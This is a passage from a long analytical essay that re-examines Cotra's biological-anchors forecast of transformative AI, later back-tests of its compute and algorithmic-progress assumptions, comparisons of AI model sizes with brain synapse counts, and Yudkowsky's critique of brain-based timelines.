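To estimate a date, Cotra compared the falling amount of computation that training would require with the rising amount that a developer could afford. She expected the price of computing to halve every 2.5 years. She also expected someone to spend $1 billion on a single training run by 2025, and spending to double every two years after that, up to 1% of the output of the world's largest economy. She expected better algorithms to halve the required computation every two to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor, until the total reduction reached a limit of between 100-fold and 100,000-fold.

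Under these assumptions, the medium-horizon anchor requires 3 × 10^34 FLOP in 2020. The requirement halves every two years until it has fallen 1,000-fold, to 3 × 10^31 in about 2040. At Cotra's prices, $1 billion buys about 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025. Falling prices and rising spending then multiply the affordable amount by about 1.87 a year, so it reaches 3 × 10^31 after 18 years, in 2043. The run would then cost about $500 billion, roughly the level at which the spending limit takes effect.

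Cotra's overall median was nine years later because she put 35% of the weight on larger requirements. She assumed that if none of the anchors was large enough, transformative AI would not arrive this century. That assumption accounts for about half of the 20% chance she gave to its arriving after 2100.

Cotra also published a conservative and an aggressive version of the forecast. According to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, the chance of transformative AI by 2036 was 2% in the conservative version, 18% in her best guess and 45% in the aggressive one. Readers could therefore see from the start that reasonable-looking changes to the inputs greatly changed the result.

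In 2023 Tom Davidson, a colleague of Cotra's at Open Philanthropy, published a model in which AI speeds up its own development. It measures progress in effective compute, the amount of computing multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, and assumes that more effective compute makes AI more capable. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports that he used Cotra's anchors to set a median requirement of about 10^35 FLOP for AI to do every job, then asked how much less it would need to do 20% of them. In the model, progress in both chips and algorithms accelerates as AI takes over more research. This brought the median forecast forward from 2053 to 2043, by Astral Codex Ten's account.

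### Growth since 2020

In February 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's assumptions with newer data from Epoch AI. A year later Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, used that comparison to examine what went wrong with Cotra's forecast. According to Alexander's version, the physical compute used in the largest training runs grew 3.6-fold a year and algorithms became 3.0 times as efficient each year, so effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year.

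Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected 3.6-fold growth in effective compute. This appears to be a mistake, since 3.6 is the figure for physical computing alone in the Epoch data. Crox put the growth in Davidson's original model at about 2.5-fold a year, and Cotra's rates for the years after 2025 multiply to between 2.3 and 2.6. In a simplified calculation, a rate of about 2.5 also fits her published date better.

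GPT-3 took roughly 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020, and the middle of Cotra's range was about 10^35, so the gap was twelve orders of magnitude. The table shows how long the gap would take to close at various constant rates.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Where the rate comes from | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Davidson's original model, according to Crox | 30 | 2050 |
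| 3.6-fold | Alexander's figure for what Cotra and Davidson expected | 22 | 2042 |
| 5.4-fold | Epoch's rate for physical computing, with algorithms improving only 1.5-fold | 16 | 2036 |
| 10.7-fold | Epoch's rates for both | 12 | 2032 |
| 21.6-fold | Epoch's rate for physical computing, with algorithms improving sixfold | 9 | 2029 |

The lowest and highest rates of algorithmic progress reflect a dispute about how to measure it. Critics of Epoch's method think it overstates progress by confusing ways to train existing kinds of model with less compute with improvements that help new, larger models. Crox used 1.5-fold a year in a conservative scenario for that reason. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithmic efficiency had improved about sixfold a year, twice the rate Alexander used. All of these rates are higher than the 1.2-fold to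 1.4-fold a year that Cotra assumed, so it is fairly clear that she underestimated algorithmic progress, but not by how much.

Cotra expected spending to rise rapidly until 2025 and more slowly afterwards. Her forecast for physical computing from 2020 to 2025 was quite accurate. Growth of 3.6-fold a year from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP gives about 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, compared with the 4 × 10^26 she had expected.

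The separate forecasts for price and spending also did well. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* found that computing power per dollar doubled every 2.07 years for the graphics processors typically used in AI research and every 2.95 years for the fastest ones. Cotra's forecast of 2.5 years is about midway between the two. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* judged her spending forecast of $1 billion for 2025 a little too high and the figures from a 2022 forecasting tournament much too low. The tournament's median for 2024 was $35 million. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, cost about $400 million to train.

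So far, nearly all of the error in Cotra's growth assumptions has come from algorithms. For the medium-horizon anchor, she expected them to become about six times as efficient between 2020 and 2025, but at Epoch's rate they became about 240 times as efficient. Effective compute in 2025 was therefore roughly twenty times her forecast, even though physical computing was slightly below what she expected.

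### The estimate of algorithmic progress

In a passage that Astral Codex Ten reproduces, Cotra had warned that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main component of the forecast.

Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained image-recognition networks published between 2012 and 2019 and measured how much computation each one needed to match AlexNet, the leading network of 2012. The best network of 2019 needed 44 times less computation. Across the six networks they tested, the requirement halved about every 16 months, so efficiency improved about 1.7-fold a year.

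Cotra then lowered this rate for two reasons. Researchers can aim directly at a single benchmark, but nobody could yet train a transformative model and measure whether the compute it required was falling. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. These reasons were sensible, but lowering the rate made the estimate less accurate. The original measurement was already much too low and accounted for about two-thirds of the error, while the adjustment accounted for the other third.

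Alexander attributes the low measurement to the choice of task. Later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress can vary tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task, on which researchers had already made the simplest improvements, while the most advanced language models still left a lot of room for better methods. If that explanation is right, measurements on today's hard tasks could overstate future progress, because researchers may eventually use up the simplest improvements there too.

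Cotra's limits on algorithmic progress were at least as important as her yearly rates. For the medium-horizon anchor, she allowed a total gain of 1,000-fold, which her rate would reach in 2040. At threefold a year, algorithms would have gained that much by about 2026. Correcting the yearly rate in her model but not the limit would still give a date that was too late if algorithms continue to improve past that limit.

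### What Crox changed

Crox's rerun of Davidson's model moved the date for AI that could automate the whole economy from 2040 to about 2030. Crox made two changes to the model, one of which replaced the biological threshold, but Alexander presents the new date as the result of putting in Epoch's growth figures.

With only the faster growth rates, the model gave a date of late 2034. Crox then lowered the computing requirement for full automation by a factor of 5,000, from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32. That change alone gave 2032, and both changes together gave late 2028. After allowing for slower growth in spending and for more and less optimistic scenarios, Crox gave an average of 2030.

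The new threshold came from estimates of task automation rather than from the brain. Crox judged that the best AI systems of late 2024, which he estimated at about 10^27 effective FLOP, could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and development. Davidson had assumed that going from 1% of tasks to all of them would take six orders of magnitude more effective FLOP. Applied to the 2024 systems, this assumption put full automation at about 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP.

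The 2.5% was largely a guess, and Crox considered anything from 1% to 10% plausible. In an aggressive scenario, which started from 10% and a smaller gap, AI would automate every task by the end of 2026. As of early December 2026, AI is far from doing that. In the conservative scenario, which started from 1% and a larger gap, AI would reach that point in about 2035.

With better growth data, Cotra and Davidson would therefore have forecast 2034 rather than 2030. The earlier date comes from also replacing the brain-based threshold with a judgement about current AI. Alexander notes that 2030 matches current opinion, but this is weak support because many people who hold that opinion have read these models or know others who have.

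Even the 2034 date depends on growth that developers may not be able to sustain. The largest training run in 2032 would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, compared with a few million for GPT-3, if physical computing grew 3.6-fold a year from GPT-3 until then, chip prices kept falling at about the rates Epoch measured, and training runs did not get longer. Crox therefore assumed that growth in physical computing would slow from about fourfold a year to 2.5-fold by the early 2030s. Faster progress on algorithms could make up for the slowdown, particularly if AI does more of the research, but the data from 2020 to 2025 cannot confirm that it will.

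### Early warnings and Cotra's revision

Some readers noticed the weakness long before Crox's comparison. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's elaborate model mostly restated the assumption that Moore's law would continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper exponentially, a developer will eventually be able to afford any fixed amount, even the evolution anchor. At 2.5-fold growth a year, for example, effective compute would rise from 10^23 FLOP in 2020 to 10^41 FLOP around 2065.

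Alexander never fully understood this objection. He replied in Astral Codex Ten that every forecast has background assumptions, such as that no meteor will hit the Earth, and that Cotra's model was useful for calculating when the growing supply of computing would be enough. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but Nostalgebraist was right that the growth assumptions largely guaranteed a forecast of AI this century, while the anchors determined only the decade. Nostalgebraist also mentioned, almost in passing, that the forecast for algorithms relied on one paper about image recognition. Alexander now regards this as the most important part of the criticism.

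Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research correctly predicted that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected, though he had two more years of data. He also thought her model was overconfident because each version of it used fixed rates for falling prices and improving algorithms, even though it allowed for enormous uncertainty about how much computing AI needs.

In the simplified calculation, if effective compute grows between twofold and tenfold a year, closing a gap of twelve orders of magnitude takes between 12 and 40 years. Fixing the rate at 2.5-fold a year leaves out that uncertainty. Treating the growth rates as uncertain would have widened Cotra's range and probably given more than a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031. Her median would not necessarily have moved, because she might have centred the wider range on the same low rate.

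The growth rate also affects how much the choice of anchor matters. The long-horizon requirement is ten million times the short-horizon one, a difference that delays AI by about 18 years at 2.5-fold growth a year but only about seven at 10.7-fold. Alexander argues that the choice of anchor hardly affected Cotra's result, since the high and low anchors roughly cancelled out and the medium-horizon anchor alone would have given nearly the same date. That holds for her average, but someone who believed only in the long-horizon anchor would have had good reason to forecast a much later date.

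*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that it was a mistake to publish an estimate that needed so many caveats. Its author once had to estimate the size of the 2025 market for carbon-fibre car parts, and persuaded his employers that no useful number was possible. Cotra had tried to limit the risk of publishing her estimate by calling her report a work in progress and asking people not to share its main charts on social media. But because she published the numbers and wrote down each assumption, her critics could find the one that was wrong, which is much harder to do with a date based on intuition.

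In 2022, well before the back-tests, Cotra moved her median to 2040, even though she had become slightly less confident that anyone would spend $1 billion on a training run by 2025. Alexander guessed in February 2026 that her median had since moved even earlier. The 2022 revision corrected more than half of the difference between 2052 and about 2032, the date that Epoch's growth rates give in the simplified calculation.

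### The anchors are still untested

Later data can test Cotra's forecast of how quickly effective compute would grow, but it can't yet show whether 10^35 FLOP is the right threshold, because nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive or how much computing it will take. If AI transforms the economy in 2030 with far less computing than Cotra's median, she will have been wrong about the threshold as well as the growth rate. If it arrives in 2050, her date will have been almost right because she underestimated both how much computing transformative AI needs and how fast computing would grow, and the two errors offset each other.

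Alexander thinks the anchors have held up well because they fit how far AI has come since 2020 and how far it still seems to have to go, though this is an impression rather than a measurement. He also argues that the short-horizon anchor is ruled out because AI systems can already complete tasks that take people hours. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR reported that public models could succeed half the time on tasks that take people up to about 27 hours.

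However, METR's horizon is based on how long a task takes a skilled person, while Cotra's is how much experience a model needs during training before it gets useful feedback. Models that learned mostly by predicting the next word, which has a very short horizon in Cotra's sense, can now do tasks that take people many hours. This supports the idea behind the short-horizon anchor, that skills learned over seconds carry over to longer tasks.

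So far, the evidence can count against only the lowest anchors. Crox's estimate for the best systems of late 2024 is equivalent to about 10^28 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is the lifetime anchor's adjusted median. Those systems did not transform the economy, but this rules out only about half of the probability under the lifetime anchor, which Cotra had given a weight of 5%, and a small part of the probability under the others.

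If training compute grows 10.7-fold a year, the largest models would reach the short-horizon median of 10^31 FLOP in late 2027 and the medium-horizon median of 3 × 10^34 FLOP in 2031. If they pass both without transforming the economy, forecasters will have direct evidence that Cotra's thresholds were too low.

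## Today's AI systems compared with brain counts

Many brain-based forecasts rest on the idea that a machine should match people once it has about as many parameters as the brain has synapses, or performs about as many operations. We can test this idea on existing models, even though nobody can yet check how much computing transformative AI needs. Models with far fewer parameters than the brain has synapses already do some kinds of expert work, but they sometimes miscount the objects in a picture.

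### Parameters and operations

The last column of the table gives the computing power needed to produce ten tokens a second, about twice as fast as people usually read. The figures are based on two operations per active parameter for each token. "Calc." marks training totals calculated from a model's parameters and training tokens, and "est." marks estimates.

| System | Parameters or synapses | Training FLOP | Running FLOP/s |
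|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1, 2018 | 1.2 × 10^8 | 2 × 10^19 (est.) | 2 × 10^9 |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 1.75 × 10^11 | 3 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^12 |
| Gopher, 2021 | 2.8 × 10^11 | 5 × 10^23 (calc.) | 6 × 10^12 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG, 2021 | 5.3 × 10^11 | 10^24 (calc.) | 10^13 |
| Chinchilla, 2022 | 7 × 10^10 | 6 × 10^23 (calc.) | 1.4 × 10^12 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | 4 × 10^11 | 4 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^12 |
| Kimi K2, 2025 | 10^12, with 3 × 10^10 active | 3 × 10^24 (calc.) | 6 × 10^11 |
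| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 | 4.5 × 10^11 active (est.) | Under 10^26 (est.) | 9 × 10^12 (est.) |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Not published | Nearly 10^27 (est.) | Unknown |
| Human brain | 10^14 to 10^15 (est.) | 10^24 in 30 years (est.) | 10^15, or 10^13 to 10^17 (est.) |

*Scaling Laws*, a guide to how models improve with size, gives about 300 billion training tokens each for GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher, and Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes the totals for GPT-1 and GPT-6 Astra from The New York Times' *What are data centers doing?* (2026). Anthropic does not publish parameter counts for its Claude models, so the Opus figures are Vladimir Nesov's guesses from a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

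Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has the most parameters in the table, but still at least a hundred times fewer than the brain has synapses. Engineers can build larger networks. In *BaGuaLu* (2022), Zixuan Ma and colleagues described a system that could train networks of up to 174 trillion parameters on a Chinese supercomputer, which they noted was more than the brain has synapses. They were demonstrating the system's speed and capacity, and a network of that size isn't useful until someone has trained it on enough data.

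Running one conversation with Llama 3.1 405B takes about 10^13 FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain and about a hundredth of his central figure. At 100 tokens a second, it would take about a tenth of his central figure.

### Training with under 10^26 operations

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Outside estimates had usually been too high. According to backslashN, the limit covers the later stages of training as well as the first. Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since Kaplan said only "most".

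10^26 FLOP is about a hundred times what a brain performs in thirty years. Google clearly passed the lifetime total in 2022, when it trained its PaLM model with about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and PaLM could not do most human work. A lifetime of brain computation was therefore not enough to produce a model that could do most human work with the methods of 2022. It may be enough with better methods, since Kimi K2 was trained with about as much computation as PaLM and is far more capable.

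Cotra's thresholds were much larger, with medians from 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP for the three neural-network anchors, but she stated them in terms of 2020 methods. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year from 2020 to 2026, 10^26 FLOP today is equivalent to about 7 × 10^28 in 2020 terms, or about 5 × 10^30 if they became six times as efficient each year. Models can therefore do some expert work with less compute than even the short-horizon median. Cotra was estimating the compute needed to transform the economy, so this doesn't refute the anchor.

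GPT-6 Astra's estimated training compute is about ten times Kaplan's limit. The estimate implies that OpenAI's largest training runs have grown about 3.9-fold a year since GPT-3, close to the 3.6-fold growth that Epoch AI measured. The largest runs have continued the trend, but some leading models needed far less compute than it suggests.

Kaplan says recent gains in ability have come mainly from algorithmic progress. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on his statement, he thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in one training run. He still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, partly because developers need it for experiments. The FLOP count for a training run leaves out those experiments, much as the count for a brain's lifetime leaves out evolution.

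### Proofs, long tasks and pictures

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, has grown quickly. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour, and METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) noted that models could not reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as a remote assistant's. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, mostly in software, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

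Those tasks have answers that a computer can check. Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

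In mathematics, where proofs can also be checked, AI has solved problems that human experts had tried and failed to solve. Researchers used it to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong user djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025.

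Abilities can also change much faster than model size. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and leading models scored under 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3% on the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's posts *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Training compute growing 3.6-fold a year would have increased only 2.3-fold over those eight months.

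Vision is a relative weakness. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When models had to answer each of four versions of a question correctly four times, the average fell to about 86%. Visual errors, mostly misjudged positions and directions or miscounted objects, made up 73% of all wrong answers.

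The models tended to do worse on the kinds of question that people did better on, with a correlation of −0.64 between human and model accuracy across 19 kinds of question. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and counting objects was among the easiest tasks for people.

Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had got wrong and dropped those that too many people missed, so the exam does not show that people are more accurate overall. Despite this selection, individual people averaged 91% on the original questions in the final set, while GPT-6.2 Astra got 98% on the full exam.

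*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) found a much larger gap on 85 puzzles that require repeated looking, such as counting separate regions in an image. Three people averaged 96.1%, and the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%. These results are from July, before OpenAI released its GPT-6 models. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) gives later examples, including a photograph of a library shelf with visible gaps. GPT-6 Astra and two other leading models wrongly answered, in all three attempts each, that two more books would not fit. Elorian picked its examples to illustrate failures, so they don't show how common such errors are.

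Extra computing while a model answers helps much less with pictures than with symbols. When Kelly and colleagues reduced how much Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned, its score for consistent answers fell by 42 percentage points in mathematics but only three in vision. More written reasoning can't recover details that the model failed to take from the image.

Robots also lag behind text-based systems. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that robots using its π0.5 model could clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data, though they often made mistakes. That October the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 household robot, and offered to have its staff guide the robot remotely through chores it had not learned. Robots have probably improved since, but in 2025 they still did not reliably do all the chores that Moravec had expected by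 2010. Developers have less recorded movement to train on than text, and a robot has to react within a fraction of a second, which makes very large models hard to use.

### A single figure for uneven abilities

It is hard to say what fraction of a brain such a system equals. The same model can produce a research-level proof and then miscount a bunch of keys. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI ability has no good scale of measurement. One degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on a thermometer, but nobody knows whether a gain of ten points on one test is as large as a gain of ten points on another. Performing a tenth as many operations as a brain doesn't give a model a tenth of a person's ability.

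A defender of brain counts could answer that different tasks use different amounts of the brain. Moravec argued in *Mind Children* that adult reasoning would be easier for computers than a small child's perception and movement, because those skills had been evolving for much longer. The results of 2026 broadly support him, which is a real success for brain-based thinking about AI. But the defense implies a separate computing threshold for each ability, and nobody has measured how much of the brain's computing goes into proving a theorem.

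Comparisons between animals also suggest that counts alone are not enough. *Beyond scaling* (Wack, 2026) proposes that rodents, primates, humans and whales differ in brain organisation as well as brain size. The proposal is theoretical, but neuron counts are consistent with it. In 2014 Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times as many as in a human brain. Nearly all of the elephant's neurons were in its cerebellum.

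### Why a parameter is not a synapse

A parameter usually takes part in more calculations per second than a synapse. Llama 3.1 405B uses every parameter for every token, so at ten tokens a second each parameter is used ten times a second. On Carlsmith's figures, an average synapse receives only 0.1 to 1 signals a second. By that measure, Llama's 4 × 10^11 parameters are equivalent to 4 × 10^12 to 4 × 10^13 synapses. Many image networks reuse parameters even more, because they apply the same small filter at thousands of places in a picture, whereas the eye and brain need separate synapses for each place.

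Numerical precision matters more for storage. Developers often keep parameters in 16 bits, whereas Samavat and colleagues found that synapses in different regions could hold about 2 to 4.6 bits. But in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), John Morris and colleagues estimated that models like GPT can memorise only about 3.6 bits per parameter, and that doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits added little. One parameter may therefore store about as much as one synapse, even though it does more computation.

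Some models also use only a small share of their parameters at a time. Kimi K2 has 10^12 parameters, and a small part of the network selects about 3% of them, or 3 × 10^10, for each token. A comparison with the brain could use the full count, which limits what the model can store, or the active count, which determines how much computing each token takes. A similar choice arises for the brain, since most of its neurons are silent at any moment.

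The amount of training data can matter more than the number of parameters. DeepMind trained Chinchilla with about as much computing as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and nearly five times as much text, and Chinchilla did better on most tests. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, or about 5,000 human lifetimes on Cotra's measure of experience.

Developers can also improve a model greatly after it has learned to predict text, usually with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports from Kaplan's data that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text before this stage, but scored 130, 133 and 140 after it on Anthropic's index of general ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model, yet scored 137 to o3's 149. Ranking those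 two by parameter count or text prediction would not have put o3 ahead.

A person's synapses keep changing throughout life, while the parameters of a deployed model normally stay fixed until its developer trains it again. Until then, the model can use new information only from the text it is given or from notes it has saved, which is a disadvantage in jobs that people learn through months of practice. Artificial nodes also vary much less than brain cells. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) presents the diversity of brain cells as a possible source of ideas for better AI.

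Frequent reuse is a reason to count a parameter as more than one synapse, while the brain's lifelong learning and complex dendrites are reasons to count it as less. Nobody knows how to combine these differences into a single number of synapses per parameter.

### Who still uses brain counts

Recent writers use brain counts to measure the scale of computing as well as to predict dates. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* expresses large amounts of computing in brain-sized units, and *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* converts amounts of hardware into numbers of possible minds. Both uses need only a rough conversion rate.

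Brain counts figure more directly in Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 and in models built on Cotra's anchors, which Alexander was still defending in February 2026.

Other people use the brain's complexity to argue that AI is far away. One example is 央证公开课's Chinese video *AI终于知道自己很难超人类了* (2026), whose title means roughly "AI finally knows it will be hard to surpass humans". It reports that one human neuron can rival a small but complex AI model and that the brain has nearly 100 billion neurons. Multiplying the size of such a model by the number of neurons gives an enormous number, but a machine may not have to imitate every neuron to do a person's work.

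Cotra now studies measurements of current models at METR. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's data on how well its models predict text from the company's own code. Since early 2026, their prediction error has fallen about seven times faster than it did from 2022 to 2025. Measures of general ability have not sped up by as much, according to Radar Digital, so even direct measurements of AI can show different rates of improvement.

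### Forecasts from task length

The main alternative to counting synapses is to extend a trend in what models can do. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) used such trends, along with war games and expert advice, to write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. They later explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their median dates were somewhat later.

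The arithmetic is much the same as for a brain-based forecast. If the time horizon is 27 hours in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach a working month of 167 hours after about 2.6 doublings, in about September 2027. It will reach a working year of 2,000 hours after about 6.2 doublings, in autumn 2028. The forecaster still has to choose which task length counts as human-level, just as Cotra had to choose a threshold in FLOP.

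The result is also very sensitive to the growth rate. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considers what happens if horizons double every month after the release of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Starting from 87 hours, they would pass 11,000 hours by the end of 2026, or more than five years of full-time work. Doubling every four months would give only about 290 hours. The post calls the faster case unlikely, and METR's November figure for public models, though based on different tasks, was far below that projection.

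Forecasts based on task length have the advantage that people can check them within months. Task length is also a closer measure of useful work than computer speed is. However, these forecasts are little help in predicting vision, movement or judgement if those abilities are improving at different rates from software skills.

### What current models rule out

Existing models do expert work with fewer parameters than the brain has synapses, which refutes the claim that a network needs at least as many. For the best models, this has to be inferred from training compute, because their developers keep the parameter counts secret. Training takes about 6 × parameters × tokens FLOP, so a model with 10^14 active parameters could process only about 170 billion tokens with 10^26 FLOP. That is one token for every 600 parameters, far too few to train it well. Most of the Claude models released in 2026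 must therefore have many fewer active parameters than a brain has synapses.

A model that uses only a few of its parameters at a time could in theory have 10^14 in total. At one byte each, they would fill 100 terabytes, or the memory of about 350 of the largest graphics processors sold in 2025. Very likely no company offers one this large to the public.

The case against a running threshold of 10^15 FLOP/s is weaker. The published models need much less than that for one conversation, but nobody outside the AI companies knows how much computing their best models use on a hard proof, or how many copies work on it together.

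One could still argue that these models match only the small part of the brain that handles text and symbols, and that a machine with all of a person's abilities will need counts as large as the brain's. Current evidence can't rule this out, but the claim is hard to test, like Moravec's explanation of Deep Blue's chess.

Progress in vision may be a better test. On the visual questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6 Astra gave consistently correct answers 74% of the time, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra 90%. If models also catch up with people on harder visual tasks and in robotics while their parameter counts stay far below 10^14, it will be hard to argue that those abilities, too, require as many parameters as the brain has synapses.

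## How much past misses should count against a new forecast

Brain-based forecasters have mostly predicted AI capabilities too early. That is a good reason to distrust a new brain-based forecast that repeats the step that went wrong before. Yudkowsky thinks such forecasts always repeat it, because facts about the brain are almost no help in predicting when people will learn to build AI. His critics reply that he is ignoring the part of the problem people can measure best. Evidence since 2021 partly supports both sides.

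### Yudkowsky's argument

According to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing people have, how much they know about building AI, and how much computing they would need at each level of knowledge. In symbols, AI arrives in the first year t when:

C(t) ≥ R(K(t))

Forecasters have good graphs of the available computing, but nobody has a graph of knowledge, or of how much computing people with a given amount of knowledge would need to build AI. An estimate of the brain's computing power measures what evolution's design uses, but engineers will probably use a different design. Yudkowsky compares Moravec's careful work on the retina to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because it is easier to see there.

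Yudkowsky tests this kind of reasoning on power use. The brain runs on about 20 watts. If matching the brain's use of a resource told us when to expect AI, AI should have arrived when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. They could do that from the start, since ENIAC, an electronic computer completed in 1945, used about 150,000 watts. This is obviously absurd, because people know roughly how differently brains and chips use energy. Yudkowsky argues that brains and AI programs also use computation in very different ways, and that comparing their computation seems reasonable only because we know less about how they use it.

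His one prediction about R is that it falls over time, because as knowledge accumulates, people find ways to build AI with less computation. He suggests that in 1960, people with an unlimited computer might have had to rerun evolution, which would take about 10^43 operations. Training a brain-sized network by gradient descent would take about ten orders of magnitude less, and he expects later methods to move closer to the computation of a single brain.

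Yudkowsky is also confident that the requirement can eventually fall below what the brain uses. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain has to do most of its work in parallel. A fast chip can do parallel steps one after another, but slow parts working in parallel can't always imitate a long chain of steps. Yudkowsky adds that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than the physical minimum for its computations. A commenter on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, jacob_cannell, disputed this figure, arguing that fast and reliable operations need much more energy than the theoretical minimum. Another commenter, Adele Lopez, replied that energy was irrelevant, because a brain could use it very efficiently and still need far more operations than a good program would.

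### How the argument has held up

The 20-watt example shows that a comparison of resources needs further support, but not that all such comparisons are equally bad. Researchers have good evidence that AI models improve when they are trained with more computation, but no similar evidence that a computer becomes more intelligent by drawing more power while doing the same calculations. It therefore makes sense for forecasters to track computing power, but the brain is a weak basis for deciding how much will be enough.

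Yudkowsky also used history to check Cotra's assumption that better algorithms halve the required computation every two to three years. At that rate, methods from 2006 should have been able to play professional-level Go with only 8 to 16 times the computation of AlphaGo, DeepMind's 2016 program. He thought this was plainly false. Cotra replied in the comments that her definition gave a strong team a few years to develop the older methods, and she still thought such a team could have matched AlphaGo several years earlier with significantly more computation. Her assumed rate did turn out to be much too low, so Yudkowsky had found a real fault in the forecast.

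Yudkowsky's more specific guesses did less well. He did not expect much from mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The method cuts Kimi K2's computation per token roughly thirtyfold. He had said that if he was wrong about the method, it would be an example of the kind of saving that makes Cotra's calculation obsolete. So he was wrong about it, but its success supports his wider argument.

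He also suspected that scaling up GPT-3's exact design to the size of a brain would give something not much better than GPT-4. Nobody has trained such a model. Today's systems are far better than GPT-4, but their developers have also changed the design and added reinforcement learning, so their performance doesn't show whether he was right. But they are still neural networks trained by gradient descent, and progress since 2021 has not required replacing deep learning.

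In Yudkowsky's dialogue, a character who speaks for Open Philanthropy objects that Yudkowsky can't call Cotra's estimate worthless and also say that it is predictably too late. If her imagined route to AI would work, her date is a rough upper bound, since people may first find a route that needs less computation. If it wouldn't work, there is no obvious reason to expect AI before her date. Yudkowsky grants that there is "some justice to that" and separates his claim into two parts. He thinks the biological estimate gives very little information about the date, and for other reasons he expects AI sooner than Cotra did.

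### Three replies

Carl Shulman, who studies the future of AI, replied in the comments that computing deserves the most attention because it has changed the most, growing by many orders of magnitude while the human labour devoted to AI has grown by only a few. He would also include labour and time in a forecast. While developers are rapidly increasing their spending on computing, they pass many possible thresholds for AI each year, so the yearly chance of AI is unusually high. If growth later slows, that chance should fall.

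Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, objected that a constant amount of labour still produces new algorithms every year. She doubted that older methods could match recent ones with any reasonable amount of extra computing. Another commenter, Mark Xu, suggested that each algorithm improves with more computing only up to a point, and that new algorithms matter largely because they raise that point. If so, credit is hard to divide between hardware and ideas, because each makes the other more useful.

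Christiano's chess tests show the same difficulty. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning the 1995 championship more than a thousandfold, and modern software about fiftyfold, which makes hardware look far more important. But 1995 software could hardly reach the 2015 standard of play on any amount of hardware, so software looks more important by that measure.

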